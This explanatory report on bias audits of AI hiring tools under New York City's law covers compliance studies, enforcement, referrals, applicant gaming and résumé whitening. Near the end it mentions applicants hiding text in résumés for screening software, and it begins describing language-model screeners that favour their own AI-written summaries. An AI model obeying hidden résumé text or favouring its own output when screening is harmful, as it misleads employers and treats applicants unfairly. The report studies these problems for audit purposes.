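Most employers have posted no audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in the fall of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

This does not show that the rest broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool is exempt, or might have an audit it prefers not to post. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the pattern may differ at shops and warehouses.

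In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. The number of ratios in each audit helps reconcile this with Gerchick and colleagues' 53%. A full audit contains 23 ratios, so even if low ratios were this rare and scattered at random, about 40% of full audits would contain at least one.

Some evidence suggests that employers hold back bad results. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and some believed many or even most tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Auditors have a commercial interest in making the problem look common, but they also see results that nobody else does. The published ratios are therefore probably better than the ratios for all the tools that employers in the city use.

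### How the auditors work

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) collected those comments for *Auditing Work* by interviewing 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Some researchers worked on both this study and *Null Compliance*, so the two are not fully independent.

Getting the data was often the hardest part of an audit. The law places its duties on employers, but vendors usually hold the records, and some resisted sharing them or cited nondisclosure agreements. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." Some auditors guessed applicants' race or gender from their names, which Groves and colleagues say the city's rules prohibit. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half of its applicants were women.

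The auditors disagreed about what independence requires. Some sold clients advice on fixing the problems they found, while others thought an auditor should only assess. For some early audits, companies used another of their own departments, which they considered independent enough. That seems to conflict with the rule, which excludes anyone employed by the company that uses the tool. Financial auditors face stricter limits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars them from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. A similar limit would make hiring audits more credible, but it could drive some auditors out of the business, because several earned more from advice than from audits.

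### Enforcement

The department has never seemed comfortable with the task. In June 2025, Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that her agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She added that it had received few complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach."

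The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the department had received two complaints in two years. The number may be low partly because it was hard to complain. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's help line, only three reached the right place, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

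The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and public posting. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that these companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the review covered employers that had at least tried to comply and could not find any that had posted nothing.

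The department agreed to 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and to part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and technical help from the city's technology office. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, citing limited resources, and said it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts these audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement, expect enforcement to become more structured. A complaint-driven system will still miss most violations, because an applicant who never receives a notice has no reason to suspect a violation.

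The Council's Local Law 25 of 2026 calls for a report on how automated employment decision tools and other algorithms affect employees. A May 2026 bill, which had seven sponsors at the time, would create an AI watchdog for the city (Hoodline, 2026). Neither measure changes what a bias audit must contain.

### The case for the law and the case against it

One auditor defended the law to Groves and colleagues as a "first pancake," which always turns out badly but has to come before the better ones. This defense has some merit, because the law created a market for hiring audits and produced the first sizable public collection of results, which made it possible to document the audits' flaws. Some clients limited the data they shared until the first results suggested a problem, and then gave the auditor full access.

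Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers had avoided them too. We don't know whether that reduced discrimination, because the recruiters who replaced the tools do not have to publish their selection rates.

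The main criticism of the law is that it gives employers a reason not to publish. If an audit shows a ratio of 0.70, publishing it gives plaintiffs evidence for the first step of a disparate impact case. Fines for hiding it could in theory reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but the chance of being fined has been very small. The employer can also lawfully avoid the duty to publish by giving the score a little less weight. The federal retreat from disparate impact has removed one reason to fear publication, but private plaintiffs can still use the figures.

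The criticism is more persuasive than the defense, because the law's benefits depend on employers with bad results publishing them. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer gives it, which would remove the easiest way to avoid an audit. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers file a compliant audit with the city before using a tool, and would keep every audit in a public collection so that missing ones are visible. Employers would still worry about lawsuits. Legal protection for those that publish would ease that worry, but only by weakening rejected applicants' claims.

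Even a complete register would omit people who reach an employer without going through the tool. In a survey of 448 computer science students, Armstrong and Metaxa (2025, *Navigating Automated Hiring*) found that those who relied more on referrals were more likely to have job offers.

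## Applicants who reach employers through referrals

A referral is a recommendation from someone the employer already knows, usually a current employee. That person may submit the applicant's name through the company's referral program, often for a bonus, or just speak to the hiring manager. Either can get an interview for an applicant the hiring tool would have rejected, and some groups have more such contacts than others. An employer can therefore use a tool that passes two groups at the same rate and still interview one of them much more often.

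### What a referral does to an application

A referral can change an application's path in three ways, each of which leaves a different record in the tool's log:

| Effect of the referral | What happens | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the screen | The application goes straight to a recruiter or manager | Nothing, because the tool never scored it |
| Adds a flag | The tool counts the referral in the applicant's favor | A score that includes the benefit |
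| Secures a human look | Someone reads the application whatever its score | Possibly a rejection, even if the applicant gets an interview |

For *Playing the Hiring Game*, Chua, Abraham and Mazmanian (2021) interviewed 31 computer science PhD students applying for internships at large technology companies. One had heard nothing for two months after applying online. She then edited her application to name an employee she wanted to work with, and the company offered her an interview the next day. Another student said that people who know whom they want to work with can get around the interviews, although the company will probably still interview them "to check all the boxes."

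It is unclear how often each effect occurs. *Race and Networks in the Job Search Process* (Pedulla and Pager, 2019) provides the closest figures, from a national survey of American job seekers. When applicants had heard about a job from someone they knew, that contact approached the employer for them about 25% of the time and put them in touch with someone at the company about 18% of the time. The survey did not record whether the application then skipped a screen. An auditor with the employer's records can check this by comparing the list of interviews with the tool's log. Anyone interviewed without a score bypassed the tool, and anyone interviewed after the tool rejected them had help from a person.

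### A fair tool in an unequal process

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to an employer. Referred applicants skip the hiring tool, and everyone who passes it gets an interview.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Referred applicants | 300 | 100 |
| Referred applicants who get an interview | 240 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Applicants the tool screens | 700 | 900 |
| Screened applicants who get an interview | 210 (30%) | 270 (30%) |
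| Everyone who gets an interview | 450 (45%) | 350 (35%) |

A bias audit under New York City's law would report the tool's impact ratio, which is 0.30/0.30 = 1.00. But the impact ratio for getting an interview is 0.35/0.45 = 0.78, which is below four-fifths, and the gap is far too large to attribute to chance (*z* = 4.6).

Referred applicants have the same success rate in both groups, and so do screened applicants. The gap arises because more of group A takes the better route. Write *r(g)* for the share of group *g* with a referral, *q* for the interview rate of referred applicants and *t* for the tool's pass rate. The group's overall interview rate is then

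*s(g)* = *r(g)* · *q* + [1 − *r(g)*] · *t* = *t* + *r(g)* · (*q* − *t*),

and the gap between the groups is

*s(A)* − *s(B)* = [*r(A)* − *r(B)*] · (*q* − *t*).

In the example this is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The second factor, *q* − *t*, is the advantage of having a referral, and it grows as the tool becomes more selective:

| Tool's pass rate for both groups | Group A interviewed | Group B interviewed | Impact ratio for interviews |
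|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 53% | 0.90 |
| 30% | 45% | 35% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 31% | 17% | 0.55 |
| 5% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 0.45 |

The tool's own ratio is 1.00 in every row. An employer that raises its cutoff to handle a large number of applications can therefore make its hiring much less equal without changing anything an audit of the tool would measure.

Group A may have more referrals simply because it has more employees at the company. If the company employs 300 people from group A and 100 from group B, and each refers one person from their own group, the groups receive the 300 and 100 referrals in the example. If one in five employees in each group refers someone from the other group instead, the numbers become 260 and 140, and the interview ratio rises to 0.86.

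The result also depends on what the referral does. Suppose the tool scores every applicant, and a referral adds enough points to raise an applicant's chance of passing from 30% to 50%. The two groups then pass at 36% and 32%, a ratio of 0.89. An audit of the tool would detect this gap because the tool's log includes the referred applicants.

Referrals can also offset a biased tool. Suppose the tool passes 30% of group A but only 20% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.67. Most of the company's employees belong to group B, so 250 applicants from that group have referrals, compared with 100 from group A. Referred applicants again skip the tool and get interviews 80% of the time:

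- Group A gets 80 interviews through referrals and 270 through the tool, a total of 350.
- Group B gets 200 through referrals and 150 through the tool, also 350.

The overall ratio is 1.00, but the 750 people in group B without a referral still face a tool that passes them less often. The equal totals would not protect the employer from a lawsuit. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for promotion in a state agency passed a written test at 68% of the white rate, but the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the Black candidates who failed could still sue over the test, because Title VII protects individuals, not just the group's total. An auditor therefore needs both the overall ratio and the ratio for the tool alone, since either can look acceptable when the other does not.

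### What computing students reported

Armstrong and Metaxa provide the most direct evidence on referrals in a job market where hiring tools are common. They studied 448 students from three Philadelphia universities (284 from the University of Pennsylvania, 153 from Temple and 11 from Drexel). The students first rated the fairness of 15 imaginary hiring processes on a five-point scale. Each process was a coding assessment, a résumé review or an interview, with one of five levels of automation, from human reviewers only to AI only.

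The students rated a process as less fair the more automated it was. They tolerated automation most in coding assessments and least in interviews. If people checked only some of the AI's decisions, students preferred that they check rejections rather than acceptances, by about half a point. Students who had used referrals rated automated processes about a third of a point lower than other students. Armstrong and Metaxa suggest that these students may see the system as easier to game.

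The students also reported how they looked for work:

| Strategy | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Practiced for coding assessments | 69% |
| Had at least one referral | 57% |
| Had friends at companies | 51% |
| Applied to more than 20 companies | 50% |
| Added keywords from the job description | 42% |
| Put their résumé through a résumé scanner | 26% |
| Had family members at companies | 19% |

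Most students used referrals sparingly. The median student had one for 3% of their applications, but the mean was 12% because a few students had referrals for nearly all of theirs.

Two things predicted whether a student looking for work had received an offer: family income and the share of applications made with a referral. A student whose referral share was ten percentage points higher was about four points more likely to have an offer. The published figures for income are heavily rounded, but they imply that an extra $100,000 a year went with an increase of about five or six points. Adding keywords, practicing for coding assessments, and having at least one referral did not predict offers.

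These results are statistically fairly weak. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the analysis of offers covered only about 150 students, probably because many did not state their income. It tested 24 characteristics at once, and neither referrals (*p* = 0.041) nor income (*p* = 0.013) would remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The sample was also too small to rule out a benefit from keywords. Students who added them were an estimated 17 percentage points more likely to have an offer, but the 95% interval runs from about 4 points less likely to 38 points more likely.

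The study is also observational. Good students may attract both referrals and offers, in which case the referrals may not have caused the offers. The survey took place in the fall, so it missed offers that came later in the year.

Armstrong and Metaxa found no significant difference in the use of strategies by race, gender or income, so their study does not show that referrals create a racial gap. It may have missed one, since only 46 of the students were Black and 18 were Hispanic. They conclude that audits should cover the entire hiring process, because applicants who bypass a tool gain an advantage that an audit of the tool cannot measure. That conclusion is sound, but the arithmetic of the two routes supports it more than the survey does.

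### Race and the value of a contact

Pedulla and Pager tested two explanations of how contacts might widen racial gaps. Black job seekers might hear about fewer jobs through people they know, or they might hear about just as many but benefit less. The researchers followed job seekers for up to 18 months in 2013 and 2014, and each survey asked about up to five recent applications. The main analysis covers 13,643 applications by 1,389 Black and white job seekers.

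The evidence supports the second explanation. Black job seekers heard about 25% of the jobs they applied for through family, friends, acquaintances or former colleagues, and white job seekers about 23%. To measure the benefit, Pedulla and Pager compared each person's applications with one another, so that fixed differences between people in ability or background could not distort the result. Hearing about a job through a contact was associated with a 6.2 percentage point higher chance of an offer for white job seekers, but only a 3.0 point higher chance for Black job seekers.

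After adjusting for other differences between applicants, they found that white applicants knew someone at the company for 65% of the jobs they had heard about through contacts, compared with 56% for Black applicants. A contact approached the employer for white applicants 25.4% of the time and for Black applicants 20.0% of the time. Even among applicants who knew someone at the company, contacts were less likely to approach the employer for Black applicants.

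These differences explain just under a fifth of the racial gap in offers among jobs people heard about through contacts. The rest could come from less influential contacts, employers giving less weight to recommendations for Black applicants, or other discrimination by employers. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It also counted any tip about a job, so the figures may not apply to formal referrals through a company program.

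Counting referrals is not enough, because groups with the same number of referrals can still get interviews at different rates. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, 200 of them referred, and the tool selects 30% of the rest for interviews. If 80% of the referred applicants in group A get interviews but only 55% of those in group B do, group A gets 400 interviews and group B gets 350, so group B's interview rate is about 0.88 times group A's.

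*Offering a job* (Petersen, 2000), an older study of a single employer, found a larger role for referrals. It analyzed all 35,229 people who applied to a midsized technology company between 1985 and 1994. Black and Hispanic applicants were at a major disadvantage, even after the study accounted for age and education. The disadvantage disappeared once the study also accounted for how each person had come to the company. This means that the gap came from racial differences in how applicants reached the company, as in the example of the fair tool, not that race made no difference to who got a job there.

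A follow-up paper by Petersen, Saporta and Seidel (2004), *Getting Hired*, offers two interpretations of that result. People with contacts may be better matched to the job, or the contacts themselves may help. Legally, an employer can defend a preference for better-matched applicants more easily than a preference for well-connected ones. The technology company's records come from before most people applied online, so we can't use them to learn how referrals work alongside a modern screening tool.

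### Gender and class

At the technology company, the differences between men and women were small, and age and education accounted for all of them. But an experiment in Malawi showed that referrals can disadvantage women (Beaman, Keleher and Magruder, 2016, *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*). A research organization there was hiring people to conduct surveys. It advertised with posters, tested the applicants and then offered each of them a fee to refer a friend or relative. The sample was 767 job applicants, according to J-PAL's summary, *The Impact of Job Networks on Women's Recruitment in Malawi*.

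The researchers decided at random whether each applicant could refer only a man, only a woman or either. Women made up 38% of the people who responded to the posters, but only 30% of the referrals when applicants could choose either. Men caused the drop, because 77% of them chose another man. Women chose other women 43% of the time, which is not significantly different from 38%.

Men did know suitable women. When required to refer a woman, they made a referral as often as men required to refer a man, and the people they referred were as likely to qualify. Tying the fee to the referred person's test performance did not lead men to refer more women. When free to choose, they referred women 21% of the time under that arrangement and 23% of the time for a fixed fee.

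Because the researchers assigned the rules at random, this is strong evidence about how these men chose, but it is weaker evidence about American employers. The people making referrals were applicants rather than employees, and some may have avoided recommending a strong competitor, although the researchers found no sign of this. The direction of the gap also depends on the workplace. Beaman and colleagues cite a study of a call center where men were less likely than women to receive referrals.

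An American employer could not safely copy the rule that required some people to refer women, because reserving referrals for one sex would be disparate treatment. It could instead ask every employee to refer several people, or advertise every vacancy so that nobody has to hear about it from a friend.

Social class affects how comfortable people feel asking for help. Chua and colleagues classed 15 of their PhD students as upper-middle-class and 16 as working- or middle-class, based on their parents' education and jobs. All of the students knew that contacts were valuable, and none reported a lack of useful ones. Most of the upper-middle-class students were happy to email strangers at a company, and almost all used informal chats to get referrals. Most of the working- and middle-class students worried about being a burden, and more than three-quarters hesitated to approach a potential contact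 without some sign of an invitation. Almost all of this second group began with a formal online application, the stage where employers are most likely to use a screening tool.

The groups differed in route and effort, but about 87% of each received an internship offer. These students were among the most sought-after applicants in the country. People with weaker credentials may lose more by staying with the formal route, which might help explain why family income predicted offers in Armstrong and Metaxa's survey. Title VII does not cover class, and the interviews provide little evidence about race because 23 of the 31 students were white.

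### The employer's case for referrals

Employers have good reasons to like referrals. *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) used personnel records from nine large firms in trucking, call centers and technology. Referred applicants were more likely to get an offer and to accept it, and less likely to leave once hired. On most measures they were about as productive as other workers, but referred truck drivers had fewer accidents and referred technology workers produced more patents. Brown, Topa and Setren also found that referred employees stayed longer at a large American corporation.

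Referrals may even help some of the people least likely to get them. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) describes research by Sterling, a professor there, which found that referrals can raise Black employees' promotion rates. For some types of promotion, referred Black employees were promoted at the same rate as white colleagues who had not been referred. Applicants who could not get a referral do not receive this benefit.

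This evidence supports having a referral program more than it supports letting referred applicants skip the screen. Burks and colleagues found that referred and other applicants had similar skills, so the employer cannot assume that a referred applicant would have passed. Most of the benefits were also measured among people the employer hired, so they may not apply to referred applicants it would normally have rejected.

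An experiment in a grocery chain suggests that an employer can get much of the benefit of a referral program without letting referred applicants skip the screening tool. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) introduced referral programs in randomly chosen stores, and staff turnover fell by 15%, mainly because employees without referrals also stayed longer. The best-supported explanation was that workers valued being involved in hiring. If so, an employer could keep its program, including bonuses, but screen referred applicants with the same tool as everyone else. This policy is an obvious candidate for a less discriminatory alternative. In the example with the fair tool, it would reduce group A's interviews from 450 to 300 and group B's from 350 to 300, assuming that referred applicants also pass at 30%. The ratio would be 1.00, and the employer could lower the cutoff to make up for the lost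 interviews.

### How courts treat word-of-mouth hiring

American courts have disagreed about whether disparate impact law lets applicants challenge word-of-mouth hiring. In *EEOC v. Chicago Miniature Lamp Works* (1991), the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for a manufacturer whose applicants typically learned about jobs from its employees. The court held that passively waiting for such applicants was not an employment practice subject to a disparate impact claim, noting that the company had not told or encouraged its employees to refer people.

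Two years later, in *EEOC v. Consolidated Service Systems*, the same court ruled for a small cleaning company whose Korean owner had hired mostly Koreans through word of mouth. By then the EEOC was claiming only intentional discrimination. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that word of mouth is a cheap and effective way to find workers, so using it does not prove a discriminatory motive. He added that in a disparate impact case, if the practice were open to challenge at all, a court would have to weigh those advantages against the effect of recruiting through an already unbalanced workforce.

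The federal appeals court in Richmond took a stricter view in *Thomas v. Washington County School Board* (1990). It ruled against a Virginia school system that relied on word of mouth, often hired employees' relatives, and had a mostly white staff. The court considered equal access to jobs more important than the convenience of these hiring methods.

*Wards Cove*, the 1989 case that led Congress to rewrite the burden of proof, also involved separate routes to jobs. The Alaskan salmon canneries hired mostly nonwhite workers for the cannery lines through a union and from Native villages. They filled the better-paid jobs, mostly with white workers, through company offices in Washington and Oregon. The plaintiffs challenged the separate hiring channels and nepotism, among other practices.

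An employer that deliberately chooses a recruiting channel to keep a group out commits disparate treatment, so a plaintiff doesn't need to claim disparate impact. Petersen and colleagues cite an employer that advertised in Polish-language newspapers to avoid Black applicants.

The Chicago decisions probably give little protection to an employer with a modern referral program. A company that pays bonuses, collects names through a form and lets those applicants skip its screening tool is encouraging referrals rather than passively waiting for applicants. Letting referred applicants skip the tool is also a specific practice, so a plaintiff can measure its effect separately. That measurement would help the plaintiff even under the strict causation standard in the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion. But the same opinion would make the employer's defense easier, since lower turnover is plainly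 a valid purpose.

Letting people skip the tool also makes the tool harder for an employer to defend. The employer would have to argue that the tool is necessary for choosing good workers, though its own records show that it interviewed 320 people who skipped it. If those it hired do the job well, a plaintiff can cite them as evidence that the tool is unnecessary, as the plaintiffs in *Griggs* did with the white employees without diplomas.

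## Applicants who change what the tool sees

Applicants without a referral can still change what the hiring tool receives. Many students in Armstrong and Metaxa's survey practiced for coding assessments or added keywords from the job description, though neither predicted whether they got an offer. Other applicants pay a coach, have a language model write their cover letter, or remove signs of their race from their application. Some hide text in a résumé for the software to read. These applicants appear in the tool's log, unlike people who skip the tool through a referral, but an auditor cannot tell from the log what they would have sent without the changes.

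Some of these changes make the applicant better at the job, while others only raise the score:

| What the applicant does | What changes |
|---|---|
| Learns a programming language the job requires | The score and the ability to do the job |
| Replaces "client care" with "customer service," the phrase in the job description | The score, which now reflects experience the applicant already had |
| Practices the puzzles in an assessment | The score, and perhaps a useful skill |
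| Lists a skill the applicant does not have | Only the score |

An applicant who learns the language has really improved, while one who invents a skill is gaming the tool. Rewording a résumé is harder to classify, because it can correct the tool's mistake when relevant experience was missed over a difference in phrasing. An auditor with performance data can check which kind of change is common by comparing employees who got the same score, some with help and some without. If those who had help do worse at the job, the help probably inflated their scores.

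### Equal scores and unequal help

Suppose a tool's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 in each of two equally large groups. The cutoff is 70, so 16% of each group pass and the impact ratio is 1.00. Applicants then learn how the tool works. People in group A have coaches, good software and friends who have taken the assessment, so they can raise their scores by up to 5 points, while people in group B can raise theirs by up to 2.

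Applicants in group A can now pass if they would have scored at least 65 without help, but those in group B need at least 68. The pass rates become 31% and 21%, a ratio of 0.69.

An audit based on last year's records, or on a vendor's test data, still gives a ratio of 1.00. A matched-application test also shows no disparity, because the tool treats identical applications alike. An audit of current records does show the ratio of 0.69, but it doesn't show whether the groups differ in ability or in the help they had.

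The employer also has a problem, because 26% of applicants now pass instead of 16%. The obvious response is to raise the cutoff, which makes the ratio worse:

| Cutoff | Unaided score needed in group A | Unaided score needed in group B | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, before anyone adapts | 70 | 70 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 1.00 |
| 70 | 65 | 68 | 30.9% | 21.2% | 0.69 |
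| 72 | 67 | 70 | 24.2% | 15.9% | 0.66 |
| 73.6 | 68.6 | 71.6 | 19.5% | 12.3% | 0.63 |
| 75 | 70 | 73 | 15.9% | 9.7% | 0.61 |

A cutoff of 73.6 brings the overall pass rate back to 16%. But if each group has 1,000 applicants, 36 people from group A who would have scored below 70 have taken the places of 36 people from group B who would have scored 70 or more.

### The theory of strategic classification

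Computer scientists call this kind of problem strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game with three steps:

1. An institution publishes a rule for accepting people, based on their characteristics.
2. Each person can change those characteristics at a cost, and does so if acceptance is worth more than the cost.
3. The institution wants to accept the people who qualified before making any changes, so it chooses a rule that allows for what they will do.

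In their opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school uses the number of books to choose pupils, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

Employers rarely publish their rules, so applicants guess from job descriptions, past rejections and advice from friends. New York City's law also makes employers tell candidates which characteristics a covered tool will assess. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a reliable defense against gaming, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule by watching its decisions.

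If everyone can add the same 5 points, the employer can simply raise the cutoff to 75, which everyone with an unaided score of at least 70 can reach and nobody else can. Hardt and colleagues prove a much more general version of this result. When the cost of a change is the difference between a value for the new characteristics and a value for the old ones, an efficient algorithm can find a rule that is almost as accurate as possible. For costs in general, even a good approximation can be too hard to compute. They tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming.

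Their model gives every applicant the same cost of raising a score, but two later papers let costs differ. In the example, suppose passing is worth 1 to every applicant. If each extra point costs 0.2 in group A and 0.5 in group B, members of group A will add up to 5 points to pass, and members of group B will add up to 2.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure what a rule costs the people who deserve to pass. They define its social burden as the average cost a qualified person would have to pay to be accepted. They prove that if an institution makes its rule more accurate by allowing for gaming, the social burden rises. The burden also rises faster for the group with higher costs. If qualified people in both groups start out with the same characteristics but group B's costs are *κ* times as high, then

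gap in burden = (*κ* − 1) × group A's burden.

In the example, *κ* is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the gap is 1.5 times group A's burden, and raising the cutoff widens it.

A gap can also arise when raising a score is equally hard for both groups, if qualified members of one group start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that, among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. A lender that raises its threshold to guard against gaming therefore puts more of the extra burden on Black borrowers. The scores and repayments are real, but the researchers had to assume how hard it is to raise a score.

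When group A can raise its scores more easily than group B, no single cutoff is right for both. In the example, the right cutoff is 75 for group A and 72 for group B. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that the employer's best single cutoff always lies within the range set by the two groups' cutoffs, however the employer weighs accepting unqualified people against rejecting qualified ones. Within that range, any unqualified people accepted are from group A, and any qualified people rejected are from group B. The employer cannot avoid these mistakes by giving each group its own cutoff, because Title VII forbids different cutoffs by race or sex.

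Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing the disadvantaged group can backfire. Suppose the employer uses a cutoff of 72 and then pays half of group B's costs of raising their scores. People in group B can now add up to 4 points, so the employer can raise the cutoff to 74 and still accept everyone in the group whose unaided score is at least 70. Someone in group B with an unaided score of 71 used to need one extra point, at a cost of 0.5. They now need three points at 0.25 each, for a total of 0.75. Nobody in group B who failed before passes now, and fewer people in group A pass. Only the employer benefits, because it makes fewer mistakes.

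The impact ratio in this case rises from 0.66 to 0.86, so an audit would record a clear improvement, although nobody in group B is better off. Keswani and Celis (2022) similarly show, in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, that making a model meet a standard fairness measure does not guarantee a smaller gap between groups in the cost of adapting to the model. If the employer had instead paid half of group B's costs and left the cutoff at 72, the ratio would have risen to 0.88 and more people in group B would have passed.

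These theorems assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly, without getting better at the job. They give good reason to expect trouble when groups have unequal help, but an auditor can't use them to work out how large the effect is for a particular tool.

### Résumés without signs of race

Some applicants hide or play down their race because they expect discrimination. *Whitened résumés* (Kang, DeCelles and colleagues, 2016) studied this practice through interviews, a laboratory experiment and a test with invented résumés. About a third of the Black and Asian job seekers in the study had done it, according to *Applying to a company that boasts of its diversity?*, a summary from the lead author's university, the University of Toronto. They changed their first name, removed experience connected with their racial group, or both.

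According to Quartz, the researchers sent invented résumés from Black and Asian applicants to 1,600 entry-level jobs. Whitened résumés were more than twice as likely to get a callback, whether or not the employer's advertisement mentioned diversity. But in the laboratory, minority job seekers were half as likely to whiten a résumé for an employer that said it valued diversity, so they were more open about their race with employers that treated minority applicants no better.

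Those callbacks are about a decade old and aren't evidence of how current language models would respond. In the matched tests described earlier, many newer models showed no racial gap or slightly favored Black names. An applicant who whitens a résumé may therefore gain nothing from the tool but still benefit when a recruiter reads it. Deleting a leadership role in a Black student association could also lower the applicant's score if the tool gives credit for leadership.

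Whitening can make a discriminatory tool look better than it is. Suppose a tool passes 40% of White applicants, 40% of Black applicants whose résumés do not reveal their race, and 20% of Black applicants whose résumés do. If 100 of 300 Black applicants whiten their résumés, 80 of the 300 pass, and the impact ratio is 0.67. If all 300 did, the ratio would be 1.00, even though the tool would still halve the chances of any Black applicant whose résumé revealed their race.

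An auditor who guesses race from names would make the opposite mistake, counting the 100 people with whitened résumés as White and getting a ratio of 0.50. An auditor who suspects whitening needs both the applicants' own statements of their race, which give the correct ratio of 0.67, and a matched-application test, which reveals the penalty that some applicants avoided.

### Help with writing

Writing help can correct an unfair signal. Milli and colleagues cite the example of grammatical errors in a job application. Errors may be a sign of carelessness in native speakers, but careful applicants who learned English later in life also make them, so a tool that penalizes errors will underrate qualified non-native speakers.

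*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) describes an experiment on a large online labor market. In June and July 2021, the platform randomly gave half of 480,948 new job seekers software that suggested corrections as they wrote the profiles that serve as their résumés. The main analysis covers the 194,700 job seekers who wrote something in their profiles and whose profiles the platform approved.

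The software reduced most kinds of error, and it improved spelling mainly among the weakest spellers. It also raised the chance of being hired within a month by 8%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. People with the software did not apply for more jobs or ask for different pay, so the better writing probably explains the increase.

The researchers checked whether employers regretted these hires. If good writing is a sign of ability, the software should have led employers to hire weaker workers. If good writing only makes ability easier to see, employers should have been just as satisfied. Employers' average private rating was 8.84 out of 10 for workers who had the software and 8.835 for those who did not. This supports the second explanation, but less firmly than van Inwegen and colleagues suggest, because only about one in 13 hires in the group with the software was an extra one. If employers had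 rated those extra workers half a point lower, the group's average would have fallen by about 0.04, well within its margin of error of 0.1.

The experiment also provides a rough test of whether writing help narrows gaps. More than 80% of the job seekers lived outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The software seemed to improve their spelling more than that of people in those four countries, though this difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. The effect on hiring was similar in relative terms:

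| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, people in the four English-speaking countries | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Hired, people in other countries | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The help raised both rates but left the ratio between them almost unchanged. Spelling evidently explained a small part of employers' preference for people from English-speaking countries.

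Unlike a spelling checker, a language model can write the whole application. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how this affected coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for each job with a price and a short written proposal. They measured how closely each proposal fitted the job post. Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to prefer tailored proposals, because the workers who wrote them put in more effort, and that effort predicted whether they would complete the job.

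In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that wrote proposals automatically. Among proposals written with it, the more tailored ones had taken less effort. Across the market, employers became much less willing to pay for tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs and could not compete on price alone. These hiring figures are simulated rather than a count of who lost work after 2023, but the data do show the collapse in proposals' predictive power.

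The two studies are fairly consistent. The 2021 software corrected what applicants had written about themselves, which made the facts easier to read without changing them. A language model can produce the tailoring that used to show effort, so employers lose a useful clue. This loss also affects the business necessity defense. An employer that validated a cover-letter score on applications from 2021 should not assume that the score still predicts anything, and it would struggle to use that validation to justify a gap between groups.

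Neither study looked at race or gender. Employers that stop trusting written applications may rely more on referrals or famous universities, and access to those is unequal too.

### Screening models that prefer AI-written text

When the employer also uses a language model, AI writing can help an applicant for a different reason. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, using the facts in the rest of it. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the stronger.

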